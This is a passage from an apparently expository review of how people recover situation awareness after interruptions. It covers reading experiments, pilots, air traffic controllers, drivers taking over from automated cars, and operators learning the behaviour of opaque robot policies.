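The readers also chose when to leave each paragraph, by pressing the space bar. They presumably thought they had finished with it, yet 15 more seconds helped. People may therefore be poor judges of when they can safely turn away. An operator who feels they understand why a robot stopped might still benefit from a few more seconds before switching to another.

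Delaney and Ericsson (2016), in *Long-Term Working Memory and Transient Storage in Reading Comprehension*, replied that the results fit LTWM theory. They proposed that readers had stored the text in long-term memory but lost easy access to it during the interruption, and had to restore that access before they could read on with full understanding. They also noted that interrupted readers still answered most questions as well as before, which seems odd if they had depended on temporary storage.

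The first experiment lets us estimate how much readers kept. The published sample questions have five options each, so guessing would give about 3.2 correct answers out of 16. Students scored 7.6 points above that level without interruptions and 5.84 points above it with them, so they kept roughly three quarters of their advantage over guessing. A theory in which the whole passage depends on short-term memory can't explain why they kept so much. But Foroughi and colleagues' explanation only requires temporary storage for the part that readers were still working out.

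The reply makes LTWM theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because whether an interruption does some harm or none, the result can be attributed to how well readers could reach the text they had stored. An experiment could separate loss of access from unfinished thinking by showing readers a reminder when they return, such as the last sentence of the previous paragraph. The reminder should help a great deal if they have only lost access, but less if they never worked out how the paragraph related to the rest.

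Later work suggests that the effect of interruptions on reading depends partly on the reader's working-memory capacity, which researchers measure with tests in which people remember items while doing something else. Foroughi (2016), in *Do Interruptions Affect Writing and Reading?*, found that interruptions reduced even simple recognition among people with low capacity. Interruptions also led people to write fewer words and produce lower-quality work.

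Low-capacity readers suffered most from interruption, which fits the temporary-storage explanation but could also mean that they stored the text in long-term memory and then failed to retrieve it. Delaney notes that working-memory capacity is related to how well people use long-term memory. For example, people with a higher capacity may be better at finding the right memory when one cue leads to several. Delaney expects capacity to matter most for people still developing their skill, which suggests that trainees would struggle first if a console kept moving them from robot to robot.

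### How long people take to resume

In 1989 Tony Gillie and Donald Broadbent published experiments with a computer game in which players collected objects from a memorised list. Neither a 30-second interruption nor one of 2.75 minutes made players do worse afterwards. Gillie and Broadbent concluded that length alone did not make an interruption disruptive.

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, thought that studies like this had used the wrong measure, because overall performance can hide a delay of half a second. They asked students to program a simulated video recorder and repeatedly interrupted them after three to seven seconds by having them follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. They measured how long students took to make their first click each time they returned to the recorder.

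The average resumption lag in the first experiment was 1.55 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds between uninterrupted clicks. The lag grew as the interruption increased from 3 to 8 to 13 seconds. In a second experiment, with interruptions of up to 58 seconds, the average lag in milliseconds closely followed the curve 1032 + 189.4 ln(*x*), where *x* is the length of the interruption in seconds. The curve gives a lag of about 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58 seconds.

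Students also chose the wrong next step more often, 10 percent of the time after 38 or 58 seconds compared with 2 percent after 3 seconds.

The activation equation predicts a logarithmic curve, since a single memory loses 1.70 units of activation between 1 and 30 seconds but only another 0.35 in the next half-minute. Monk and colleagues used this to explain Gillie and Broadbent's result, arguing that most of the decay had already happened after 30 seconds. This explanation doesn't quite work, because a logarithmic curve flattens but never stops rising, and theirs would add about a third of a second between 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes, slightly more than between 3 and 13 seconds. Their other explanation, that the older measures were too crude, is more convincing. They also warned against drawing conclusions about interruptions of more than a minute, so their results may not apply to an operator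 who has been away for two.

Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found the same effect of duration in the Tower of London, a planning puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi. People interrupted by mood questionnaires for 18 seconds took longer to make their next move than people interrupted for six. More complex interruptions also increased the delay. In their third experiment, Monk and colleagues varied both the duration and the difficulty of the interruption, and found that the effect of duration depended on how demanding the interruption was. They took this as evidence that people rehearse their goals when the interrupting task allows it.

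This seems to contradict Oulasvirta and Saariluoma, whose readers did equally well after easy and hard arithmetic. But the experiments measured different things. Readers had plenty of time to answer questions about a text full of connected ideas, while students using the video recorder had to remember which button came next. A single click has few meaningful links to anything else, so LTWM theory would predict that it is harder to recover. Either the difference in material or the difference in measurement could explain the conflict, and their effects can't be separated using these studies alone.

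Preparation helps in both settings. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, studied the interruption lag, the interval between a warning and the interruption, such as the time a phone rings before someone answers. People who had a warning period resumed more quickly. They may have used the time to strengthen their memory of the goal or to connect the goal with something they would see on their return. The 15-second pause in Foroughi's experiment similarly helped comprehension. A console could give operators a few seconds' notice before it switches them to another robot, though there may be no time for this when a robot has stopped on a crosswalk.

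In all these experiments, the original task returns automatically. At work, people have to remember to return to it, and they may never do so even if they remember the task itself perfectly. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma cite a study in which some workers failed to resume what they had been doing after 41 percent of interruptions.

### Skilled readers and real comparisons with novices

None of the reading experiments compared experts with novices. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma counted their students as skilled because they had been reading for at least ten years. This is a sensible way to test whether skilled people can cope with an interruption, but it can't show that they cope better than beginners. Foroughi and colleagues left open whether experts reading about their own field might be unaffected by interruptions.

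McNamara and Kintsch came closest to testing whether knowledge protects people from the effects of interruption, because they varied how familiar the subject was. Interruptions in mid-sentence slowed people more when the text was less familiar, as one would expect if knowledge does protect them. But they changed the texts rather than comparing specialists with beginners on the same text, and interruptions did not reduce recall for either kind of text.

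Oulasvirta and Saariluoma state that experts suffer systematically less than novices when they have a lot to remember. Their example is blindfold chess, where the comparison is difficult because a novice can't play ten games blindfold.

Even a study that compares experts with novices could mislead. Suppose that experts remember 20 facts about a scene without an interruption and 18 with one, while novices remember 8 and 6. After the interruption, the experts remember three times as much as the novices, but each group has lost two facts. That loss is 10 percent for the experts and 25 percent for the novices, so whether expertise protected the experts depends on whether the loss is counted in facts or as a percentage. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving novices more time with the scene, until both groups remember the same amount, before interrupting them.

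Interruption experiments would also need a group of experts who first see the scene when the others return to it. If the newcomers act as quickly and as well, the returning experts may have gained nothing from their memory of the scene, and their advantage over novices would come from what they knew before they first saw it. If the newcomers are slower or make more mistakes, the difference would show how much remembering the scene helped.

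## How pilots, controllers and drivers recover situation awareness

Unlike a page of text or a chess diagram, a radar screen changes while the controller is looking away. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers almost three nautical miles during a 40-second phone call. Even if the controller remembers its position from before the call perfectly, that position is out of date.

Interruption experiments with texts test whether people still remember what they read, but people watching a radar screen or a road must also check whether what they remember is still true. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, pointed out that models of interruption had mostly dealt with tasks that don't change while people are away, such as programming a device. In experiments they ran with colleagues, people watched a map of simulated airspace for signs of a threat, such as an aircraft that left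 its air lane, sped up or turned inbound. With only the map, they missed as many as 48 percent of the significant changes during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds.

They also missed 30 percent of the changes that happened while they were watching. If they would have missed that many anyway, the interruption added at most 18 percentage points, and most of the misses came from the general difficulty of noticing changes.

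Research on change blindness supports the same conclusion. When viewers see two versions of a picture with a brief blank screen in between, they often need a long time to find even a prominent difference, and they tend to overestimate how well they will do. St. John and Smallman suspect that people take in only the details they need at the moment, so they have little to compare the new scene against. LTWM theory implies that experts should have more to compare, because they should at least have stored whatever they had worked out about the scene. On either view, people will easily overlook a change in something they had never thought about.

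### From the old scene to the next one

St. John and Smallman divide recovery from an interruption into four stages. The first is preparing beforehand, such as by setting a reminder. When people return, they retrieve their goals and the state of the task, detect what has changed, and then work the changes into their understanding of what is happening and what will happen next.

An invented example shows what a controller must do in the stages after the interruption. The phone rings as Flight 88 passes 12,000 feet, descending to 10,000 at 1,500 feet a minute. The controller hangs up 40 seconds later.

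1. Retrieve the old state. The call sign on the screen reminds the controller of the altitude, the rate of descent and the instruction to stop at 10,000 feet.
2. Sample what may have changed. Forty seconds at 1,500 feet a minute is 1,000 feet, so the controller expects to see 11,000. Flight 88 deserves a look before an aircraft that was cruising level.
3. Update. If the screen shows 11,000, the new number replaces the old one and the plan stands. If it still shows 12,000, the pilot has stopped descending.
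4. Project. With 1,000 feet to go, the aircraft should level off in another 40 seconds, and the controller can judge whether that is soon enough.

In the third step, the sign of trouble is an altitude that exactly matches the one the controller remembers, so comparing the screen with a mental snapshot would reveal nothing wrong. Remembering how the altitude was changing and where it was supposed to end up helps the controller notice the problem. The instruction is useful to remember because it remains valid until the controller issues another, whereas an altitude goes out of date within seconds.

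A colleague who had just sat down would see 12,000 feet and have no reason to worry, unless the display also showed the instruction or the rate of descent. No one can infer from general knowledge of air traffic what this pilot agreed to do. If LTWM gives returning experts an advantage over equally skilled newcomers, that advantage should appear in cases like this one.

Sampling is harder when objects look alike, because after an interruption the person has to match the objects in the new scene to those in the old one. After a gap of a second or two, people can assume that the nearest similar object is the same one. St. John and Smallman think matching may become nearly impossible after a longer gap on a display crowded with similar symbols. Controllers can identify aircraft by call sign, but a driver who remembers a white van in the next lane may not know whether it is the one now in the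 mirror.

Researchers have used eye movements to study how people recover situation awareness. In *Situation awareness reacquisition in a supervisory control task*, Gartenberg, McCurry and Trafton had people guide several unmanned aircraft around hazards and found patterns of eye fixations that marked when they were regaining awareness after a side task. Later experiments used videos of an operator at work and a task in which participants guided the vehicles themselves. After an interruption, people looked at more objects, spent less time on each, took longer to resume, and were more likely to return to objects they had looked at before.

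The researchers explained this with the memory-for-goals model, in which extra scanning makes up for what has faded from memory and familiar objects serve as cues for old goals and plans. LTWM theory could explain the return to old objects equally well. But an aircraft that deserved attention before the interruption usually still deserves it afterwards, so a newcomer with the same priorities might look at it too. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that anyone was retrieving a stored scene.

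Tests of recovery tools also suggest that people have difficulty spotting what changed. St. John and Smallman report that instant replay, which shows the missed period again at high speed, was worse than no tool, although people like the idea, because users still had to spot the changes themselves and stop watching the live scene to do so. The researchers' own design, CHEX, was more successful. It lists each change in a table at the edge of the workspace, and selecting a row circles the aircraft on the map. People took 29 percent longer to find the critical changes when the display instead circled every aircraft that had changed than they did with CHEX. Interruption aids also helped people recover faster and more accurately in a simulated mission with unmanned aircraft, described in the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*.

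A list of changes helps even someone who remembers little of the old scene. A replay shows everything a person missed, but they still have to find what matters in it. The list worked and the replay didn't, which suggests that much of the work of recovery is finding the changes. A good memory makes this easier, but people still have to do it themselves.

### Measuring LTWM skill in pilots

If stored scenes matter, people who are better at storing them should have better situation awareness. In *The Role of Expertise, Working Memory Capacity, and Long-Term Memory Retrieval Structure* (1999), Young Woo Sohn asked whether pilots differ in awareness because of their working-memory capacity or their skill at using long-term working memory. Sohn and the psychologist Stephanie Doane then published a series of studies on this question.

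One study involved 25 student pilots, who averaged 60 flight hours, and 25 instructors, who averaged 907. Both groups first took two tests of working-memory capacity unrelated to flying. Tilted letters appeared one at a time, and the pilot said whether each was normal or a mirror image. At the end of the series, the pilot had to recall either the directions of the tilts in order (the spatial test) or the letters themselves (the verbal test).

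Sohn and Doane modelled their test of LTWM skill on Chase and Simon's chess experiment. Pilots studied two cockpit displays for 40 seconds and then counted backwards by threes for 30 seconds, to clear their short-term memory. They then filled in eight readings, including altitude, heading, power and rate of climb, from one of the displays, without knowing in advance which one it would be. In six trials, the displays showed two successive moments of a routine flight. In three others, the readings made no sense together and no pilot would ever see them. A pilot's LTWM skill was the percentage recalled from the plausible displays minus the percentage recalled from the implausible ones.

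The last task measured situation awareness. The pilot read a goal, such as an altitude of 3,500 feet, a heading of 180 degrees and a speed of 90 knots, and saw a cockpit display for 20 seconds. A second display then replaced it, showing the aircraft about five seconds later. The pilot had to judge whether the aircraft would reach the goal in the next five seconds if nobody touched the controls. This resembles recovering situation awareness on a small scale, since the pilot has to compare a remembered state with a visible one and predict what the aircraft will do next.

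| Average result | Student pilots | Instructors |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of plausible displays | 56% | 65% |
| Recall of implausible displays | 35% | 37% |
| LTWM skill (the difference) | 21 points | 28 points |
| Spatial capacity | 3.03 items | 3.50 items |
| Verbal capacity | 3.49 items | 3.68 items |
| Situation awareness (*d′*) | 1.24 | 1.55 |

The measure *d′* shows how well a pilot distinguished sequences that would reach the goal from those that wouldn't, with zero meaning guesswork. Instructors scored higher than students on *d′* and on long-term working memory skill, but their capacity did not differ reliably from the students'.

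Across all 50 pilots, LTWM skill accounted for 15 percent of the variation in situation awareness, capacity for another 9 percent, and the interaction between the two for 7 percent more. Capacity mattered mainly for pilots with low LTWM skill, as those with high skill did about equally well whatever their capacity. Sohn's dissertation likewise reports that LTWM skill was critical for experts with low capacity.

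When Sohn and Doane analysed the groups separately, capacity predicted the students' awareness and LTWM skill predicted the instructors'. *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness* reports more specifically that the best predictor was spatial capacity for novices and, for experts, spatial LTWM skill for combinations of attitude (the angle of the aircraft) and power. Pilots control an aircraft through attitude and power, which largely determine the other readings. A pilot who remembers a raised nose and high power can expect the altitude to be rising, so this memory stays useful for longer than the memory of a particular altitude.

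The contrast between novices and experts is tentative. In the study of 50 pilots, a direct test found no significant difference between the groups in how capacity and LTWM skill related to awareness, and Sohn and Doane advised caution about the separate analyses. Doane (2003), in *New Measure of Complex Cognitive Abilities*, found a similar pattern in later research that included 52 student and instructor pilots from the US Navy. Capacity predicted how often novices chose the wrong controls, while LTWM skill predicted how well experts judged the future state of the aircraft. Because these are different outcomes, the results don't show that novices and experts use different kinds of memory for the same task.

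The studies provide stronger evidence that working memory capacity and skill are separate. Ericsson and Kintsch had suggested that capacity tests partly measure acquired skill. Among the 50 pilots, however, capacity and skill had a correlation of only 0.20, and Doane's later research found no correlation. These capacity tests used tilted letters rather than sentences, so the results don't settle the original claim about reading.

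The LTWM score may not measure LTWM. In real flight, the instrument readings constrain one another. A pilot who remembers only "climbing turn to the left" can fill in the direction of the pitch, the bank, the rate of climb and the rate of turn, and Sohn and Doane gave partial credit for a correct direction. This guessing fails when the readings contradict one another, so subtracting one score from the other does not remove what the pilot's schemas contributed. Chunking theory also predicts that instructors will recall more after a 30-second delay, because at eight seconds per new chunk, 40 seconds is long enough to store about five chunks in long-term memory.

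Sohn and Doane acknowledged that they had measured retrieval structures only indirectly and had not identified their form. They suggested that pilots organise a display using familiar flight scripts (a kind of schema), such as a cruise climb or a descent for landing. The results show that knowledge of flying improves memory for flights and is associated with better situation awareness, as every theory of expertise would predict.

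### A test that blocks short-term memory

Mark Jodlowski, who had worked with Doane on pilots' situation awareness, concluded in a 2008 dissertation that the earlier research had not established that anyone was using LTWM. Jodlowski then had ten pilots, all qualified to fly by instruments alone, think aloud as they watched simulated flights. From time to time the simulation froze, the screen went blank, and the pilots answered questions about the flight, either at once or after a demanding 30-second task that kept them from holding the answers in short-term memory.

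Both the pilots' comments and their answers showed signs of LTWM. The pilots concentrated more on where the aircraft was and how they would control it than on the exact readings. Jodlowski concluded that they were using a retrieval structure built around their strategy for the flight. Their awareness also appeared to be hierarchical, as in Endsley's three levels.

This is better evidence than a score for filling in dials, because the questions concerned a flight the pilots had been following and trying to understand. But it doesn't distinguish LTWM from template theory, under which experts can also store new details in long-term memory within seconds. The test also didn't include newcomers, who might have inferred some of the answers from a brief look at the last screen. Because the flight was paused during the 30 seconds, the pilots never had to update an old memory.

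Jodlowski's results also fit a 2007 model by Frank Durso, Katherine Rawson and Sara Girotto, which treats situation awareness as comprehension of a changing environment, much like a reader's comprehension of a text. On this view, the exact numbers on the dials correspond to the wording of a story, and a pilot's sense of where the flight is heading corresponds to the situation model. Zimny's readers remembered the situation long after they had forgotten the wording, and a pilot can likewise manage without remembering the airspeed from a minute ago. The comparison helps explain why experts remember what they do, but it doesn't show how much stored events and schemas each contribute, because a situation model can draw on both.

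Freezing a simulation and hiding the screen may also exaggerate the part that memory plays. Cak, Say and Misirlisoy (2020) put 36 professional pilots through a difficult flight in a full-flight simulator and measured their awareness in two ways. The offline method hides the displays before asking questions. The online method leaves the displays in view, so a pilot who knows where to look can do as well as one who remembers. *Effects of Working Memory, Attention, and Expertise*, a thesis with the same number of pilots and the same two kinds of measurement, gives the results:

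| How researchers measured awareness | What predicted the scores | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, displays hidden | working-memory capacity and expertise | 58% |
| Online, displays visible | inhibition, divided attention and expertise | 52% |

Inhibition here means the ability to suppress a distracting response. The percentages are probably too high, because there were several predictors and only 36 pilots. The change in predictors is more informative. Capacity mattered when pilots had to answer from memory, and attention mattered when they could look at the display. Expertise helped in both cases, so some of what experts know must help even when they don't have to remember the display.

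Neither method quite suits someone returning from an interruption. An offline test demands too much memory, since the person could read the present state from the screen. Online questions about the present state won't reveal whether the person knows what the aircraft was doing a minute ago, which the screen may not show.

### What three control instructors remembered

Air traffic controllers keep track of many aircraft whose positions and instructions constantly change, which should make them good candidates for LTWM. Jaworski (2013), in *A Naturalistic Study of Long-term Working Memory Capacity*, had three air traffic control instructors work through four complex scenarios. They could see the traffic on radar in two scenarios and followed it entirely by ear in the other two. They recalled the traffic twice during each scenario and once at the end.

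Triplett, Jaworski and Neville (2014), in *An Examination of Long-Term Working Memory Capacity*, report that the controllers recalled an average of five to eight aircraft with radar and three to six without it. The controllers gave two or three details for most of these aircraft. Different experts gave the details in much the same order. According to Jaworski, the position of an aircraft usually came first and seemed to bring its other details to mind.

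Eight aircraft with three details each add up to 24 facts, many more than short-term memory can hold. But a controller who remembers each aircraft as a single chunk has only five to eight items to hold, which is more than Cowan's limit of four but close to Miller's seven. Triplett and colleagues therefore concluded that the results are consistent with LTWM but do not rule out working memory alone. A demanding task between the traffic and the recall, like Jodlowski's, would have made the test more decisive.

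The regular order also fits a rival theory. Jaworski described the controllers' memory as a set of templates, each centred on one aircraft, with four slots for particular kinds of information. That is close to Gobet and Simon's idea, although Jaworski presented it as support for LTWM. The study included no novices, so it can't show that the order comes from expertise, since trainees might also start with an aircraft's position.

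Without radar, the controllers recalled more of the actions they had assigned to aircraft and recalled them earlier. They may have adjusted what they stored to what they would need, since a controller who can't see an aircraft has to work out its present position from its last report and its instructions, much as the controller of Flight 88 worked out an altitude. LTWM theory predicts such anticipation. But the finding is only suggestive, because there were only three controllers and the scenarios differed between the two conditions.

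### Drivers who were not watching

A driver who has been watching a film while the car drove itself has little memory of the current scene to retrieve, so they have to start by looking around. Long-term working memory (LTWM) can help only after that, by letting the driver keep track of the new scene.

Researchers have measured how long drivers take to recover situation awareness by varying how early an alarm sounds. *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers* (Wright, Samuel and colleagues, 2016) built on an earlier study by Samuel and others. In that study, younger drivers who were busy with another task while the car drove itself needed at least eight seconds to become as aware of the situation as drivers who had been in control throughout.

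Wright and colleagues tested middle-aged drivers in a simulator. Some drove manually, and others let the car drive and received an alert 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. A latent hazard is one that isn't visible yet, such as a pedestrian who might be about to cross from behind a parked lorry. A driver who anticipates this watches the front of the lorry. The middle-aged drivers anticipated more hazards than younger drivers and reached the awareness typical of manual driving sooner.

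The result supports schemas rather than LTWM. To look for a pedestrian behind a lorry, a driver has to know what lorries tend to hide, but doesn't need to remember the past minute on this particular road. The researchers explained the result by years of driving, which could plausibly provide that knowledge. But middle-aged drivers may also be more cautious than younger ones, for instance, or less absorbed in whatever they were doing before the alert. Comparing new and experienced drivers of the same age would separate these explanations.

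*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies in which age had no consistent effect on how quickly drivers took over. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wright's result, because a driver can take the wheel quickly without knowing where a pedestrian might appear.

Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, measured more directly how awareness grows with viewing time. Thirty-four people watched video clips showing 1 to 20 seconds of ordinary traffic, with no earlier memory of the scene. After each clip, they reconstructed the scene on a screen by placing cars around their own and indicating how fast each was going relative to it. Their estimates of the number of cars improved with viewing time and levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. They also glanced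 at the mirrors less often as a clip went on. Lu suggested that they first worked out the overall layout and then turned to individual cars.

Counting cars belongs to Endsley's first level. To test decisions as well, Lu showed 32 people similar clips, some of which ended with a car ahead slowing to a stop in their lane. The participants chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, brake or do nothing. With nine seconds to watch, they chose correctly in only 75 percent of the dangerous situations. So a driver may have found nearly all the other cars and still not know how to respond.

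The hazard made people's reconstructions only slightly worse, except in the one-second clips, where the stopping car held their attention and kept them from checking the rear-view mirror. A driver who swerves after such a short glance may know what is ahead but not what is in the lane they are moving into.

If people need this long to build a picture of the traffic, one remedy is to have them start earlier. In Lu's last experiment, 41 drivers used a simulated car that could prompt them, 12 seconds before a pedestrian crossing, to watch the road. If pedestrians then stepped out, drivers received a second message to take over, five seconds before the car would have hit the pedestrians. With both messages, drivers looked at the road when prompted and handled the takeover better than with the second message alone. They also reported less workload and more trust.

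The first message gave the drivers about seven seconds to look around before they had to act. In that time, they could memorize where the pedestrians were and what the pedestrians seemed about to do, so the takeover no longer came as a surprise. Lu's experiment can't show whether the drivers did better because of these memories or because they were looking in the right direction when the second message came.

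### Ten seconds to take over

Rules for automated cars allow an Automated Lane Keeping System to control both steering and speed on motorways while the person in the driver's seat does something else, but that person must take over within ten seconds of a request. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports a test of what people can do in that time.

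In two driving simulators, the car drove itself for two to four minutes while 97 participants watched films, played Tetris, read magazines, did puzzles, sipped water or pretended to eat popcorn. In one scenario, the car approached roadworks at 68 mph, and the driver needed to slow down after taking over. In the other, a traffic jam cleared, and the driver needed to speed up from 37 mph. Choosing the right speed served as a sign that drivers understood why they had to take over.

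Many participants took over quickly even though nobody had told them about the ten-second rule. Some needed longer, and even putting the cap back on a pen could slow a takeover. Participants responded more slowly and less consistently at the roadworks than in the clearing traffic jam. The average difference was less than half a second, but a car at motorway speed covers about 15 metres in half a second.

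The fastest drivers to take over were not always the best prepared. Participants who had been using a phone often kept using it as they began to drive, so their short takeover times did not show that they knew how to respond to the road conditions. Eye-tracking showed that participants mostly looked at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked the mirrors. They would have been slow to notice an overtaking car like the one that viewers in Lu's study had to locate behind their own.

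Unlike Wright's study, this one doesn't test what experience contributes, because its participants represented the general driving population and it wasn't designed to compare experts with beginners. The researchers told participants to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe, but later judged this instruction too vague. Some participants may therefore have skipped mirror checks because they didn't think the task required them, rather than because they were unable to make them.

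Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight people with exceptional knowledge of driving, professional assessors who train driving examiners in the Netherlands. The assessors rode through real traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself, though a hidden driver controlled it. Each assessor sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel, a video view of the road and screens in place of mirrors, and said what they were thinking throughout.

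The drivers took back control 43 times without a request, compared with about 84 times when the car asked them to. They kept checking the lanes beside them, watched for merging traffic, and said they needed to know how much free space was around the car. When a request came, they described taking over as almost a reflex. They could respond this way because they already had a current situation model and needed only to add whatever had prompted the request.

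Drivers who do look away can need more time to recover than the rules allow. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers' visual attention took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of normal driving. Some people may be able to drive safely after ten seconds, but drivers are still catching up when the law treats them as being in control.

The assessors' vigilance may reflect their instructions as well as expert habit, since they were told to monitor the system and take over whenever they thought it necessary. Thinking aloud probably also kept their attention on the road. The researchers used a language model to identify themes in the assessors' comments, and two other models produced similar themes, but none of this can show how the same people would have behaved if they had been watching a film. The study also had no ordinary drivers for comparison. If experts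 do prefer to keep their picture of the scene up to date, they avoid having to recover it, but an operator looking after more than 20 robots can hardly do the same.

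## Whether operators can learn what an opaque robot policy will do

The Dutch driving assessors know traffic thoroughly, but they could not have learned from it how a particular automated car responds when a lorry drifts out of its lane. An operator who takes over a delivery robot is in a similar position. Much of what the operator knows is about the street and the objects in it, and stays true whatever software controls the robot. But the operator can learn about the policy only if it behaves in regular ways that a person can notice.

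### The street and the policy

The operator of the robot that stopped at the lowered ramp knows that drivers raise their ramps when they finish unloading and that parked scooters stay where they are. Someone who had steered these robots for a year without any automation would know the same things.

Knowing the policy includes knowing its usual sequences of actions, the signs that it is in trouble, and its error boundary, which separates the cases it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. The examples in the table's last column are invented.

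| What the operator wants to know | Knowledge of the street | Knowledge of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Why has the robot stopped? | The ramp blocks the direct route | It usually stops about a metre from a ramp, but also at some dark shadows |
| Will it get moving by itself? | The driver will probably raise the ramp soon | It often finds a way round after one reversal, but rarely after two |
| Is it safe to hand back control? | The gap beside the scooters is wide enough | It copes with upright scooters, but not with ones that have fallen over |

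An operator could steer the robot around the van knowing only the street, but they need to know the policy when deciding whether to step in and when handing back control. Otherwise, they may rescue robots that would have freed themselves, which wastes attention when there are 20 to look after. They may also return control to a robot that then drives straight back to the ramp.

Whether a robot can get through a gap can depend on its software as well as its size. Hudson, Talbot and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing*, describe robots that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and its partners built to explore tunnels and caves. Their large tracked robot was 0.78 metres wide, but the narrowest passage it could reliably drive through by itself was 1 metre. An operator who knew only the robot's width would expect it to fit through a 90-centimetre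 gap, and would need to know something about its software to predict that it might get stuck there.

### What experience meant in the CSIRO study

Jiang and colleagues studied 27 people using a simulation of the same tracked robot, and found that novices stepped in earlier than more experienced participants. To find out whether stepping in helped, they later ran the simulation forward from each intervention and measured how much more of the tunnels the robot explored.

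The robot covered more ground after experienced and intermediate participants intervened than it did without help. Interventions by novices made no significant difference. In one of the four scenarios, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow tunnel without recognising the danger, while experienced participants tended to guide it away from places where it would get stuck. These comparisons are tentative because the experienced group had only five people, but they fit the idea that experienced operators know roughly where a robot's error boundary lies.

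One scenario was difficult even for people with experience. The robot drove normally until late in the run, when it turned into a long tunnel it had already explored and ignored a short one it hadn't. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and overall the robot did better alone than with human help. This kind of error is harder to spot than a robot stuck against a wall, because a robot driving smoothly in the wrong direction looks much like one that is doing well.

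Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they intervened. Among the 19 who rated their confidence on a ten-point scale, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. Novices apparently did not realise how little they knew about the robot.

The study is less relevant to opaque policies because its robot did not run on one. Hudson and colleagues describe an earlier version of the software, in which engineers had designed most of the robot's behaviour. The robot headed for frontiers, the edges of the space it had mapped. A planning program searched for a drivable route, and a prioritised list of behaviours determined the robot's speed and direction. One behaviour moved the robot away from nearby obstacles when the planner could not find a route. The object detector, which recognised items such as backpacks and drills in camera images, was the part they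 describe as trained on data. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, describe the later system as combining a learned object detector with laser-based mapping.

The experienced participants had therefore become familiar with a robot that drove largely by rules. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was against a wall, because it "sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time". This useful pattern may have come from a rule as simple as the one about backing away from obstacles. The study can't show whether people would find equally dependable patterns in a learned policy.

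Engineered rules do not guarantee that operators will understand a robot either. Robinson and colleagues ran about ten hours of search missions with real robots, 16 missions in total, some with a human operator and some without. After watching the robots work alone, operators rated them as more competent and trusted them more. Yet they reported that the robots' behaviour was not always transparent or understandable, even when a mission had gone well, so people may come to rely on a robot well before they can predict what it will do.

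### Learning behaviour without knowing its causes

People can learn how a policy tends to behave without knowing how it works, just as riders learn what frightens a particular horse without knowing anything about its brain. If a robot nearly always reverses once before it goes around a van, an operator who has seen this often enough can expect the reversal. On this argument, the reasons for the policy's behaviour matter little, as long as the behaviour is regular and the operator sees enough of it.

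Experiments offer some evidence that people can learn to predict a robot's behavior from examples. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) showed learners how a simulated robot behaved and tested them along the way. A program used each learner's answers to estimate what they believed about the robot, then chose further demonstrations to correct their mistakes. This method reduced learners' regret by 43 percent compared with a baseline. Regret is how much worse a learner's predicted route was than the robot's best route, according to the robot's own scoring.

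In this line of research, a robot moves around a small grid and chooses the route with the highest reward, *R* = *w* · *φ*. The list *φ* describes what happens on a route, such as how many moves the robot makes and how many muddy squares it crosses, and *w* gives the weight of each. Learners have to work out this scoring from the routes, without ever seeing the weights.

Suppose the robot loses one point for every move and an unknown number of extra points, *m*, for crossing a muddy square. It makes two extra moves to avoid one muddy square, so *m* is at least 2. On another map, it crosses the mud because avoiding it would take four extra moves, so *m* is at most 4. From these two examples, the learner can predict that the robot will make one extra move to avoid mud but not five.

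In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) used a fixed set of examples to teach 39 people two robot policies. One robot delivered packages, and the other could pick up a skateboard to save energy. Coloured shapes replaced mud and other features so that people could not rely on what they already knew about those features. During the lesson, one group only predicted routes, another also explained their predictions, and the third had to explain and correct a wrong route first. Everyone then predicted routes on new maps, and 30 people returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later.

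The teaching methods produced no significant differences in either test. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got slightly worse, which Narayan interprets as a sign of better retention. But differences of this size could easily arise by chance in groups of 8 to 12 people.

Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about what the robot gained or lost on each route, and they generally predicted its routes better than the others. Only two relied mainly on copying earlier examples, too few to show much about how well that works. Narayan points out that people who are good at the task may naturally reason in terms of gains and losses. Still, unlike a memory of particular routes, a rule about how many moves the mud is worth applies to maps the learner has never seen. Such a rule resembles the general knowledge in a schema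 more than the stored details of a situation model.

These experiments show that people can learn something about a policy from its behaviour alone. But the grids had only 12 or 30 squares, and each policy was the best possible one for a short list of gains and losses. A policy trained to imitate human demonstrations has no such list for an operator to discover, and it may treat two similar obstacles differently. The lessons were also much too short to produce expertise.

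### Patterns in view and patterns inside the model

Research shows that vision-language-action models, a type of learned policy that includes Google's RT-2, fail in recurring ways, some of which are easy to see. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures, gives examples in which a robot misses an object but carries on as if it had picked it up, freezes partway through a task, or lets an object slip from its gripper. An operator could learn to recognise all of these.

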